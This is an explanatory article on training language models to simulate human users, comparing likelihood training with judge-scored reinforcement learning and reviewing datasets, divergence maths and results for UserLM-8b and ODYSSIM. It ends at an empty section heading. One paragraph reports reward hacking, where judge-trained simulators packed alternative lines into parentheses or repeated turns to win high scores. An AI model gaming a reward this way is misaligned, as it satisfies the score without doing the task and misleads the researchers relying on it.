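# Training language models on the log-probability of human replies to simulate people in conversation

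## Predicting what a person will say next

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Most people know such models as assistants like ChatGPT, which answer questions and carry out requests. A model can also take the human's part in a conversation and write what that person says next. Researchers call a model in this role a user simulator, especially when it talks to an AI assistant.

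Researchers train language models to simulate people in conversation in two main ways. They can raise the probability that the model gives to what the person actually said at that point in a recorded conversation. Or they can let the model write its own reply, have a second model score it, and train the first towards higher scores. Papers from 2025 and 2026 reach different conclusions about which works better, partly because they use different measures of success.

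The simplest version of the task uses only the conversation as input. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) give a model the first *t* − 1 turns of a dialogue between two people and have it predict turn *t*. The model gets no information about the speakers beyond what they have already said.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, add a goal so they can direct the simulator to a chosen task, such as getting help with a piece of code. They could not steer the simulator without a goal, but when the goal spelled out every detail, the simulator copied the details into its turns. They settled on a summary of what the user wants that leaves out the specifics. The simulator must also end the conversation itself, which it does by producing a special marker in place of another turn.

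In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulate particular individuals. They give their model some of each person's earlier chats or posts, along with a short persona that another language model wrote from that material.

The most immediate use of these simulators is testing assistants. Standard benchmarks mostly pose a complete question and grade a single answer, while people tend to reveal what they want bit by bit. With a simulator, developers can run thousands of multi-turn conversations and find where the assistant loses track. Assistants can also practise with a simulator during training. Social scientists are interested in whether simulated people could replace survey respondents or experimental subjects, and Wang and colleagues suggest putting groups of them together to study collective behaviour. Naous and colleagues are more cautious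 about replacing people. They see simulation as a way to find flaws that affect broad populations, and think that work in fields like law or science still needs real experts.

Simulating a person well requires different behavior from being a good assistant. If someone believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an accurate simulation of that person should give Sydney as the answer. Real users leave out details, type as little as they can, and phrase things confusingly. When they have what they came for, they usually leave without saying so. They also stick to their purpose when the assistant proposes something else, whereas an assistant should adapt. Developers train assistants to have the opposite habits, which is probably one reason assistants simulate users poorly when they are only prompted to do so.

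### Tokens, log-probability and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the preceding text. To measure how well it predicts a real reply, researchers give it the conversation followed by that reply and record the probability it assigned to each token in the reply, without having it generate any text.

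Suppose one person asks when the library shuts, and the other answers "No idea, sorry". With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Probability given what came before | Natural logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| idea | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| , | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| sorry | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| (end of turn) | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Whole reply | 0.0032 | −5.74 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.0032, so the model gave this exact reply a chance of about 1 in 300. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers add the probabilities' logarithms instead. The sum, −5.74, is the reply's log-probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the better the model predicted the reply.

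Longer replies nearly always have lower total log-probabilities because they have more tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this, and here gives an average of −1.15 per token. Perplexity is e raised to the negative of that average, which here is e^1.15, or about 3.2. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token in the reply a probability of 1.

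A single badly predicted word raises the perplexity a lot. If the model had given "sorry" a probability of 0.004 instead of 0.4, with everything else unchanged, the perplexity would have risen from 3.2 to 7.9.

For a whole test set, Naous and colleagues pool the tokens of all the human turns. With *N* tokens in total,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | everything before it) ).

Pooling gives long replies more weight than short ones. Wang and colleagues, who use log-probability as a reward in one of their comparisons, average within each reply instead, so that a three-word answer counts as much as a paragraph. Per-token perplexities from different papers also aren't directly comparable if the models split the same sentence into different tokens.

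### Training on the reply and training on a score

Likelihood training trains the model on this measurement. The loss on each example is the negative log-probability of the real reply, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce it. If the model writes no hidden reasoning before it replies, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

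Developers who fine-tune an assistant normally mask the user's turns, so the model reads them as context but isn't trained to predict them. A user simulator has to produce those turns. Naous and colleagues therefore train their model on the human turns and use the assistant's turns as context.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on text that the model itself has written. The model produces a reply, a scoring procedure returns a number (the reward), and the update makes well-scored replies more probable and badly scored ones less so. Most of the simulator experiments that use rewards rely on group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. For each prompt, GRPO samples several replies, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every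 token in that reply. For example, if four replies have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the tokens in those replies get −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4 respectively.

So a reply's score matters only relative to the others in its group. If all four replies had scored 0.9, the rewards would not have pushed the model in any direction. GRPO also limits how much the model gains from moving its probabilities far in one update, and penalizes it for drifting away from a reference copy. Gandhi and colleagues sample groups of 16 replies per context, while Wang and colleagues sample groups of 4.

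*DeepSeekMath* also includes a formula that covers both SFT and GRPO. Each update raises or lowers the log-probability of some text by an amount scaled by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from the dataset and the coefficient is always 1, while in GRPO, the model generates the text and the coefficient depends on the reward.

The reward can come from a reward model or from a prompted judge. To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt and record which one people preferred. They then train a language model to give each reply a single score that tends to be higher for the preferred reply. In the usual version, which Lambert describes in detail, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is σ(*r*A − *r*B), where *r* is a reply's score and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a two-point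 lead to 88%.

A prompted judge is an existing language model with written instructions, for example to rate from 0 to 1 how well a generated reply preserves the meaning of the real one. The number it returns is called a judge reward. Unlike a reward model, a prompted judge needs no extra training. Developers can change what it favours by editing the prompt, whereas changing what a reward model favours requires new comparisons and another training run. However, Lambert reports that language models acting as judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on the benchmarks for reward models.

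Training with a judge can still use human data. Gandhi and colleagues show their judge the real reply and have it rate how much of that reply's meaning and information the generated reply captures. Wang and colleagues show theirs both replies and have it decide which one the person wrote. In both cases, the real reply affects the reward only through the judge's assessment.

Any such score is a proxy for what researchers want, and training can raise the score without achieving that goal, which is called reward hacking. Some of the models that Gandhi and colleagues trained with a judge put several alternative lines in parentheses within one turn, and others repeated recent turns word for word. The judge scored these replies highly even though people don't talk that way. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared.

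### Where the conversations come from

This work repeatedly uses four collections of conversations, and "what a real person said" means something slightly different in each.

*DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017), the oldest of these datasets, contains 13,118 short two-person dialogues about topics such as work, holidays and shopping, with about 8 turns each and 15 tokens per turn. People wrote the dialogues for websites where learners of English practise conversation, so the real reply is a line that an author invented for a character, in tidier language than people use when they talk.

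WildChat is much closer to natural behaviour. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats logged, and collected about a million conversations. Ai2, the research institute behind the collection, warns that the service mainly attracted developers and others connected with the IT sector, so coding questions are common. The logs also contain many near-duplicates. Naous and colleagues removed them from the 478,498 English conversations in their copy, which cut the total by about a fifth. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 but has huge, seemingly unexplained spikes in daily traffic towards the end. For that reason, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use develops over time, keeps only the conversations from before September 2024.

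Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) created the dataset in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* by paying 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models, which produced 8,011 conversations. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and values, and the dataset links the answers to that person's chats, which makes PRISM attractive for simulating individuals. But the setting is somewhat artificial. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. They required at least two turns per conversation and encouraged people to vary the length, so the point at which someone stopped is weak evidence of when they would have stopped on their own. They also instructed the assistants to stay within 50 words. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with both human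 and simulated users, notes that these assistants were the frontier models of 2023. People may well talk differently to the far more capable assistants of 2026.

The Reddit threads come from ConvoKit (Chang, Chiam and colleagues, 2020), a software toolkit with ready-made collections of conversations. It stores each comment with its author and a pointer to the comment it answers, so a researcher can rebuild the chain of comments that led to a reply and find what the same person wrote elsewhere. People in these threads are mostly talking to each other rather than to an assistant, often with an audience in mind.

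To train on these collections, researchers split the conversations into examples, each with one turn to predict and everything before it as context. Gandhi and colleagues get *n* − 1 examples from a dialogue of *n* turns, because the first turn has no context. They get 76,052 examples from 11,118 DailyDialog training dialogues, and the model learns to predict both speakers' turns. For WildChat, Naous and colleagues train the model to predict only the user's side. It predicts the opening turn from the goal alone, then each later user turn, and finally the marker that ends the conversation. A conversation with *K* user turns yields *K* + 1 examples, and 343,951 conversations yield 1,047,930. Wang and colleagues take one example from each Reddit thread, with the user's last comment as the turn to predict.

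The context in these examples is always the recorded conversation, even where the model would have said something else a few turns earlier. If the same person appears in both the training and test data, a model can score well by learning that person's habits. Naous and colleagues keep all of a user's conversations in either the training set or the test set, and Wang and colleagues also test on people who are not in the training data.

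A simulator can be trained on the probability it assigns to a person's real reply, or on a judge's score of the reply it writes. Each example contains a context and the one reply the person gave. Likelihood training takes that reply as the target, although the same person might easily have said something else. A judge can give credit for other replies, but then the simulator learns whatever the judge rewards.

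## What each objective asks the model to become

The optimum of an objective is the behaviour that scores best on it. Training rarely reaches the optimum, but it pushes the model towards it. Suppose that at one point in a conversation people give only three replies, with 50% saying A, 30% saying B and 20% saying C. Real conversations allow many more replies, but the algebra is the same. P denotes these human probabilities, and Q denotes a model's probabilities for the same replies.

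### The optimum of log-probability

The average of the likelihood loss, −log Q(*y*), over all the replies people give is the cross-entropy, which splits into two sums:

−Σ P(*y*) log Q(*y*) = −Σ P(*y*) log P(*y*) + Σ P(*y*) log [P(*y*) / Q(*y*)]

The sum that contains only P is the entropy of human replies. It measures how unpredictable people are, and training can't change it. The sum with the ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from people to the model. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise, because ln *z* is below *z* − 1 except at *z* = 1. So the lowest possible loss is the entropy, and only a model that gives every reply the same probability as people do can reach it.

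In the example, a model that matches the human reply probabilities has an expected loss of 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an expected loss of 1.55 nats. It correctly ranks A as the most common reply, but its loss is 0.52 nats higher because it gives A too much probability.

Statisticians have studied the same problem in weather forecasting. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the probabilities they announced and what happened. In *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2007) call a rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by announcing the probabilities they believe. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, as are several others, including the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

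The logarithmic score has the practical advantage of being local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Computing the Brier score for a whole reply would also require the model's probabilities for every other possible reply. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result by the statistician José Bernardo that, under some regularity conditions, every proper local score is a constant times the log-probability, plus a term that the forecast can't affect.

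The constant has to be the same for every outcome, so dividing each reply's log-probability by its own length removes the guarantee. The optimum becomes proportional to P(*y*) divided by the length of *y*. If A, B and C had 2, 4 and 8 tokens, the best model would give them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07, which overstates the short reply. Pooling the tokens avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues' reward also divides by each reply's length, but it scores the model's hidden reasoning, so the effect on replies is less direct.

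Another drawback is that the logarithmic score has no lower limit. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) mentions an old criticism that the score is too sensitive to small changes in the forecast. If a model's probability for C falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, its expected loss rises by 0.46 nats, almost as much as the penalty for the overconfident model above. Hardly anyone using the models would notice the difference, since both almost never say C.

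### Missing replies and invented replies

The KL divergence changes if P and Q swap places. The forward KL, which appears in the cross-entropy, weights each reply by how often people give it. The reverse KL, Σ Q(*y*) log [Q(*y*) / P(*y*)], weights each reply by how often the model gives it. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, explains that the forward KL goes to infinity as the model's probability for something in the target distribution approaches zero, while an outcome that the model never produces contributes nothing to the reverse KL.

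A model that always outputs A has an infinite forward KL, because people also say B and C, but its reverse KL is only 0.69. Suppose half of another model's replies are nonsense that no person would say, and the rest are divided among A, B and C in the right proportions. Its forward KL is 0.69 and its reverse KL is infinite. Likelihood training therefore penalizes a model heavily for leaving out replies that people give, and much less for producing replies that they don't.

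A low forward KL limits how wrong a simulator's probabilities can be. By Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* also uses, the error in any reply's probability is at most the square root of half the divergence. A simulator within 0.02 nats of the human distribution would therefore have every probability right to within 0.1. The same bound holds for any group of replies, such as all refusals. But the bound is absolute, so it is of little use for a reply that only 1% of people give. The divergence for a whole reply also adds up over its tokens, so 0.02 nats is hard to reach for anything longer than a few words.

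In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured forward and reverse KL for 24 simulators. They had a language model describe the user's behaviour in each conversation, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and compared how often each cluster occurred in real and simulated conversations. UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on the likelihood of real users' turns, had a lower forward than reverse KL on both coding (0.328 against 0.388) and writing (0.392 against 0.424). One would expect this pattern from likelihood training, but this is only one model, and its training data overlapped with the test conversations. The theory also concerns single replies, so it applies only loosely to this comparison of behaviour over whole conversations.

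### The optimum of a similarity reward

Now suppose a judge scores how similar the model's reply is to the real one. Any reply has a similarity of 1 to itself. A and B are somewhat alike, with a similarity of 0.4, while C has a similarity of 0.2 to either of them. The expected reward for a reply is its average similarity to what people say:

- A earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.66
- B earns 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.54
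- C earns 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36

A model that mixes these replies gets the weighted average of their rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. So the best strategy is to say A every time, which gives a reward of 0.66, compared with 0.564 for imitating people perfectly.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that when training maximizes expected reward, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. This happens even if the reward is perfect and the model explores every possibility, so it is a separate problem from the judge exploitation that Gandhi and colleagues observed. The argument applies only when the reward is fixed. A discriminator that researchers keep retraining could learn to spot a model that gives one reply too often.

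A stricter definition of "similarity" doesn't solve the problem. If a judge gives 1 when the reply matches the real one word for word, and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability that the model gives to the real reply. Always saying A earns 0.5, while imitating people earns 0.38. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score, and show that it leads forecasters to exaggerate whatever they think most likely.

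The likelihood objective differs from this reward only in taking the logarithm of the model's probability. Under the linear score, moving probability from C to A always helps, because more people say A. Under the logarithmic score, a little extra probability on a reply raises the score in proportion to P(*y*)/Q(*y*), so the gain is larger for replies the model gives too little probability. The gain is the same for every reply only when Q equals P, and then moving probability between replies no longer helps.

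Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at how the collapse develops during training. In their simplified setting, the logarithm of the ratio between two replies' probabilities changes at the rate

*p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

where *p* is a reply's current probability and *a* is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Starting from a perfect imitation of people, *p* × *a* is about 0.048 for A, −0.007 for B and −0.041 for C. So A gains on both of the others straight away, and even a model that had already reached the human distribution would move away from it. If two replies tie for the best reward, the one that is already more common gains on the other while there is still something worse to replace.

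Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on a small grid with four equally good targets. The model put most of its probability on one target, despite a bonus for exploring. When they divided each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, the model found all four. In theory, this change leads the model to give each outcome a probability proportional to its reward.

With the similarity judge, this fix would give probabilities of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23. The model would no longer collapse, but a simulator also needs the right proportions, and people say A more often than that. With the exact-match judge, the fix does recover the human distribution, because the expected reward for each reply is then its human probability. The expected update also becomes identical to the likelihood update.

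A theorem by Gneiting and Raftery suggests another repair, which keeps the similarity judge. The model's score becomes its average similarity to the real reply, minus half the average similarity between two replies that it generates independently. The subtraction penalizes repetition. In the example, imitating people now scores 0.564 − 0.282 = 0.282, the highest score possible, while always saying A scores 0.66 − 0.5 = 0.16.

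However, the similarities have to be symmetric and mathematically consistent with each other, roughly as if they were dot products between vectors. A prompted judge's scores are not guaranteed to meet this requirement. The similarity judge that Wang and colleagues use deducts points for content that the real reply doesn't contain, so swapping the two replies could change the score. Similarities computed from embeddings, which represent texts as vectors, would be easier to make consistent, but two replies with different meanings could then share a vector, and training would not teach the model the right balance between them.

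### Adding a KL penalty

GRPO's penalty for drifting away from the reference model changes the optimum. With π for the model being trained and π₀ for the reference, the objective is

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, differentiate with respect to the probability of one reply, and set the result to zero:

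*r*(*y*) − β (log [π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(*y*) gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

So the best model is the reference distribution with each reply's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The table uses the similarity rewards from the example and a reference that already matches people perfectly, which is the most favourable case for a simulator.

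| Model | A | B | C | Expected loss (nats) | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches people | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.564 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 1.04 | 0.576 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 0.637 |
| Optimum at β = 0.01 | nearly 1 | 0.000004 | nearly 0 | 9.94 | 0.660 |
| Always says A | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.660 |

At β = 0.1 the penalty reduces the collapse, but C still falls from one reply in five to about one in sixty. Gandhi and colleagues used β = 0.001 with their judge. At that setting, the optimum in this example would give B a probability of less than 1 in 10^50. This figure is only a guide, because a real training run stops long before the optimum and GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group. But a penalty that weak does very little to preserve the less common replies.

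*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every reply some probability as long as the reference does. That's true, but a probability of 1 in 10^50 is effectively zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) instead considers the ratio between two replies' probabilities, which a fixed difference in reward multiplies by e^(difference/β). Here the reward gap of 0.12 between A and B gives a factor of e^1.2, or 3.3, at β = 0.1, and about 160,000 at β = 0.01.

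When the reward objective includes a KL penalty toward a reference model, two replies that earn the same reward have the same probability ratio at the optimum as in the reference. Lowering the penalty weight β doesn't change that ratio. The reference is normally the model that training started from, which may be nothing like the human distribution. If an assistant almost never gives curt replies, training it with a judge that scores curt and polite replies equally won't make curt replies more common relative to polite ones.

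Discussions of this subject often contrast SFT, which minimizes a forward KL and covers all the modes of the data, with reinforcement learning, which minimizes a reverse KL and concentrates on one mode. Lambert draws this contrast and adds that reinforcement learning tends to preserve more of the model's existing knowledge, because training with a reverse KL can move one part of the distribution and leave the rest alone.

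The contrast is right about the direction of the divergence but can mislead about the cause of the collapse. Training with the usual penalty minimizes a reverse KL to the reward-weighted distribution in the formula above. At β = 0.1, that target already gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02, so a model that matched it perfectly, with zero KL in both directions, would still produce C far too rarely. GX-Chen and colleagues also find that switching to a forward KL penalty doesn't reliably fix the problem. They propose changing the target by raising the rewards of good but rare outputs until those outputs are as probable as a good common one. If A, B and C all counted as good, the optimum would give each a probability of one third, so the replies would be varied but still wouldn't match how often people give each one.

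The direction of the KL matters more when the model can't represent its target exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that in that case a small β favours the achievable model with the highest expected reward, almost regardless of how much variety it has lost. In the paper's setting, where outputs are either valid or invalid, training can gradually narrow the model to fewer valid outputs, even though a varied set would score just as well.

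### The case for likelihood, premise by premise

Gandhi and colleagues call log-probability a "distribution-matching objective", and Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use the same reasoning to recommend base models as simulators. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The goal is a simulator whose replies have the same distribution as people's replies.
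2. The recorded replies are samples from that distribution.
3. The model can fit the distribution with the data available.
4. Researchers will use the model by sampling replies from it.

If all four hold, likelihood training is the natural choice, because the human distribution is its only optimum. None of them holds completely.

#### Is the human distribution the goal?

Always giving the most likely reply is sometimes better than matching the human distribution. If a company wants one guess at what a customer will say next, it should guess A, which will be right half the time. A guess drawn from the human distribution would be right only 38% of the time. Korbak and colleagues accept a similar argument for translation and summarization, where one good output may be all anyone needs. Most uses of simulators, though, require a range of replies. If C is an angry complaint, a developer who tests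 an assistant against a simulator that always says A won't find out how the assistant handles complaints.

Wang and colleagues object to both log-probability and similarity because the same person could have replied differently. But this affects the two objectives very differently. Since any of several replies could appear in the data, a model trained on log-probability does best by spreading its probability over everything people might say. The average loss is correct even with only one reply per context. With a similarity reward, the model does best by picking a single reply that is close to most of the others.

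Their objection is stronger against the idea that exact wording is what matters. Log-probability treats "No idea, sorry" and "Sorry, no idea" as different outcomes, but a researcher may only care how often people say they don't know. Matching the full distribution of wordings would also match the distribution of meanings, so the goal isn't wrong, but it may be far more detailed than the researcher needs.

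Kang and colleagues write the human distribution that the model learns as a mixture over speakers. Sampling a reply means first picking a person who might plausibly be in the conversation, then picking something that person would say. A model that sees only a short conversation should therefore spread its probability across different possible speakers. If it is run twice from the same opening, it may continue as two quite different people, which Kang and colleagues don't count as an error. A researcher who wants the model to simulate a particular person has to give it more information about them.

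#### Are the data samples from it?

The replies are samples from the data the researchers collected. An optimal model trained on DailyDialog would produce lines like those written for language learners, and one trained on WildChat would produce messages like those of its users, many of whom are developers. Kang and colleagues state that their argument assumes a representative corpus. The objective cannot correct for people missing from the data or separate real replies from logging errors. If 1% of the recorded turns are garbled, an optimal model will produce garbled turns 1% of the time.

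A judge's reward could in principle help by giving garbled text a low score. But a judge that compares replies with the recorded ones has the same gaps in its data, and it adds its own biases.

#### Can the model fit it?

The cross-entropy argument is about the average over all the replies people would give, but training uses only a finite sample of them. If we collect ten replies to the example context, there is an 11% chance that none of them is C, and a model that copied the observed frequencies would then give C zero probability. Real datasets are much sparser, usually with one reply per context. A large enough model could drive its training loss to zero by memorizing each recorded reply, but it would predict new replies very poorly.

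Likelihood training can work because models generalize between similar contexts. If people often apologize when they can't answer a question, the model can learn this from thousands of different questions. Researchers test how well a model generalizes by measuring the log-probability it assigns to human replies in conversations kept out of training.

Kang and colleagues also compare a model's average loss on human replies with its average loss on its own samples, which would be equal if the model had the human distribution. They tested seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on five collections of conversations. The two losses were close for the base models, but the instruction-tuned models had a very low loss on their own text and a much higher loss on human text. For the overconfident model in the example, the loss would be 0.39 on its own samples and 1.55 on human replies.

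This is good evidence that instruction tuning narrows the distribution. It is weaker evidence that base models have the right distribution, because a wrong model can also have the same loss on its own replies as on people's. For example, a model that gave replies A, B and C a probability of one third each would have a loss of 1.10 on both, however often people give each one.

Limited capacity can make a model put probability where the target has little. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) describes this for a model with a single peak fit to a target with several. Minimizing the forward KL stretches the model's peak to cover them all, even if much of the probability then falls in the gaps between them. Language models are far more flexible, but Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, argue that they similarly give a little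 probability to every word. They can't reliably identify which words are impossible in a given context, and the loss is infinite if a word given zero probability does occur.

The hedging barely raises the loss but makes the generated text noticeably worse. Suppose a model spreads 1% of its probability at each step over words that make no sense there. Its loss rises by only 0.01 nats per token, which raises its perplexity by about 1%, but 18% of its 20-token replies will contain at least one such word. Someone who looks only at perplexity may miss a problem that anyone reading the replies will quickly notice.

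#### Will researchers sample from it?

Because of these stray words, developers rarely sample from a model's raw probabilities. Many lower the temperature T. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If we treat each reply as a single token, a model that matches people exactly would output A 66% of the time at T = 0.5 and 92% of the time at T = 0.2. At T = 0 it would always output A, as would a model that maximizes the similarity reward, so the benefit of matching the distribution would be lost.

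Truncation removes the least likely words without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. The common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. Hewitt and colleagues show that it can cut too much. GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p at 95% removes every other word that could come next. They recommend removing a word only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to how uncertain the model is at that point. People rated long documents generated this way as more plausible. Newer models probably need less truncation than GPT-2 did, but any cut-off is still a choice between keeping some nonsense and losing some of the rarer things people really say.

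Small errors also matter more once the simulator has to continue from its own earlier turns instead of recorded ones.

Kang and colleagues suggest leaving the base model's probabilities unchanged and having an instruction-tuned model choose among several sampled replies. The results depend heavily on how it chooses. If it rated A highest and always picked the highest-rated of eight samples, the simulator would output A 99.6% of the time. If it only removed replies that made no sense and picked at random from the rest, A, B and C would keep their proportions of 5 to 3 to 2.

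## What likelihood training on real conversations has achieved

In October 2025, Naous and colleagues released UserLM-8b, a simulator trained on the user's side of WildChat conversations. After de-duplication, there were 384,336 conversations, including those used for testing. A typical user goal was to get recommendations for places to see in Algeria. The team started with Meta's 8-billion-parameter base model, Llama3-8b-Base, and trained it for 227 hours on four GPUs, which is little compute by current standards.

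### How well the models predict real people

The table gives perplexity on users' messages when the model is given the user's goal. The WildChat figures are for held-out users, and the model was not trained on PRISM. The Instruct models are Meta's assistants, prompted to act as users.

| Model | WildChat | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UserLM-8b | 4.33 | 7.42 |
| UserLM-1b | 7.78 | 10.33 |
| Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | 16.08 | 20.80 |
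| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 21.40 | 36.29 |
| Llama3-8b-Base | 48.13 | 40.86 |

On both datasets, UserLM-8b assigned the tokens of real messages about five times the probability that Llama3-8b-Instruct did, on average (geometric mean). The larger user model predicted these messages better than the smaller one, but the larger assistant predicted them worse than the smaller assistant.

The goal makes the task somewhat easier because GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant from 2024, wrote it after reading the whole conversation, including the messages the model had to predict. Without the goal, UserLM-8b's perplexity rises to 5.60 on WildChat and 14.92 on PRISM, still far better than Llama3-8b-Instruct's 26.19 and 40.25. The gap between the user models and the others was largest on the opening message.

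*ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used the same objective on a much larger and more mixed collection of 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources. It started from base versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Only part of the collection is conversation between people or between people and assistants. About two thirds of the rows come from AlignX, a dataset about personal preferences, although the researchers sampled it at a small fraction of its natural rate. The rest includes survey answers, psychology experiments and some dialogue that language models wrote. WildChat supplies only about 165,000 rows.

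Many of the sources don't say who is speaking, so Zhou and colleagues had a language model write a short description of the speaker from the first 60% of each conversation. Like UserLM's goals, these descriptions reveal something about the messages they are based on. They are also useful, because anyone using a simulator will probably want to specify whom it should play. Perplexity was 13% higher when the researchers trained their smallest model without the descriptions but supplied them at test time.

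For the 8B model, training reduced overall perplexity from 12.54 to 4.95. Perplexity on conversation fell less, from 14.23 to 7.62. Much of the overall gain came from two other categories, reasoning about what others believe (9.72 to 2.01) and judgments and preferences (34.17 to 4.03). Many targets in those categories are ratings or short answers in a fixed format, which a model can learn to predict without getting much better at conversation.

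On the conversation category of the same test, UserLM-8b scored 11.62, compared with 14.34 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B assistant, which splits text into the same tokens. UserLM-8b is still ahead, but the difference is about 20% instead of fivefold. This category includes court hearings, film scripts and Wikipedia discussions, and there is little reason to expect a model trained on messages from ChatGPT users to be good at predicting those.

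### How the simulated users behave

Since perplexity can miss problems in generated text, Naous and colleagues also ran six tests on messages that the models wrote.

| Test | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of opening messages (%) | 94.55 | 74.42 | 94.01 |
| Words shared with the goal (%) | 2.69 | 7.68 | 1.68 |
| Ending at the right point (F1) | 63.54 | 1.38 | – |
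| Probability of being human, by a detector (%) | 80.21 | 3.31 | 90.15 |
| Staying in the user's role (%) | 93.95 | 38.85 | – |
| Sticking to the goal (%) | 94.65 | 70.95 | – |

The variety score compares the words in pairs of opening messages and is higher when the two messages have less in common. GPT-4o's openings resembled each other much more than people's did, even though its prompt described how users tend to write.

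The ending test measured whether each model left the conversation where the PRISM participant had left. The F1 score combines the share of a model's endings that were right with the share of real endings it matched. GPT-4o hardly ever left, and UserLM-8b did much better. PRISM's instructions partly determined when people stopped, so no model should be expected to score near 100.

In the role test, the simulated user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. Someone who wanted to know the answer wouldn't normally supply it, but GPT-4o did about 60% of the time because it reverted to acting as a helpful assistant.

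The last test works similarly, except that the assistant suggests a different topic. It is the only one of the six tests scored by a prompted judge, GPT-4o. The human-likeness score comes from Pangram, a commercial classifier for detecting AI text, and the other four use word matching or counting, so a judge's bias is unlikely to explain UserLM-8b's lead. GPT-4o was a weak baseline on some tests, though. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in the user's role 80% of the time and stuck to the goal 89% of the time.

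Zhou and colleagues found a similar shift in style. On 1,100 test prompts, their model's median reply after likelihood training was 18 words long, compared with 23 for people, 116 for a Qwen3 assistant and 83 for GPT-5.5. It used Markdown formatting in 1.6% of replies, compared with 2.9% for people and over 22% for both assistants. Em dashes appeared in 0.5% of its replies and 2.1% of people's, compared with 78% of the Qwen3 assistant's and 41% of GPT-5.5's. These counts suggest that the model slightly overshoots, writing replies a bit shorter and plainer than people's.

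### What happens to the assistants

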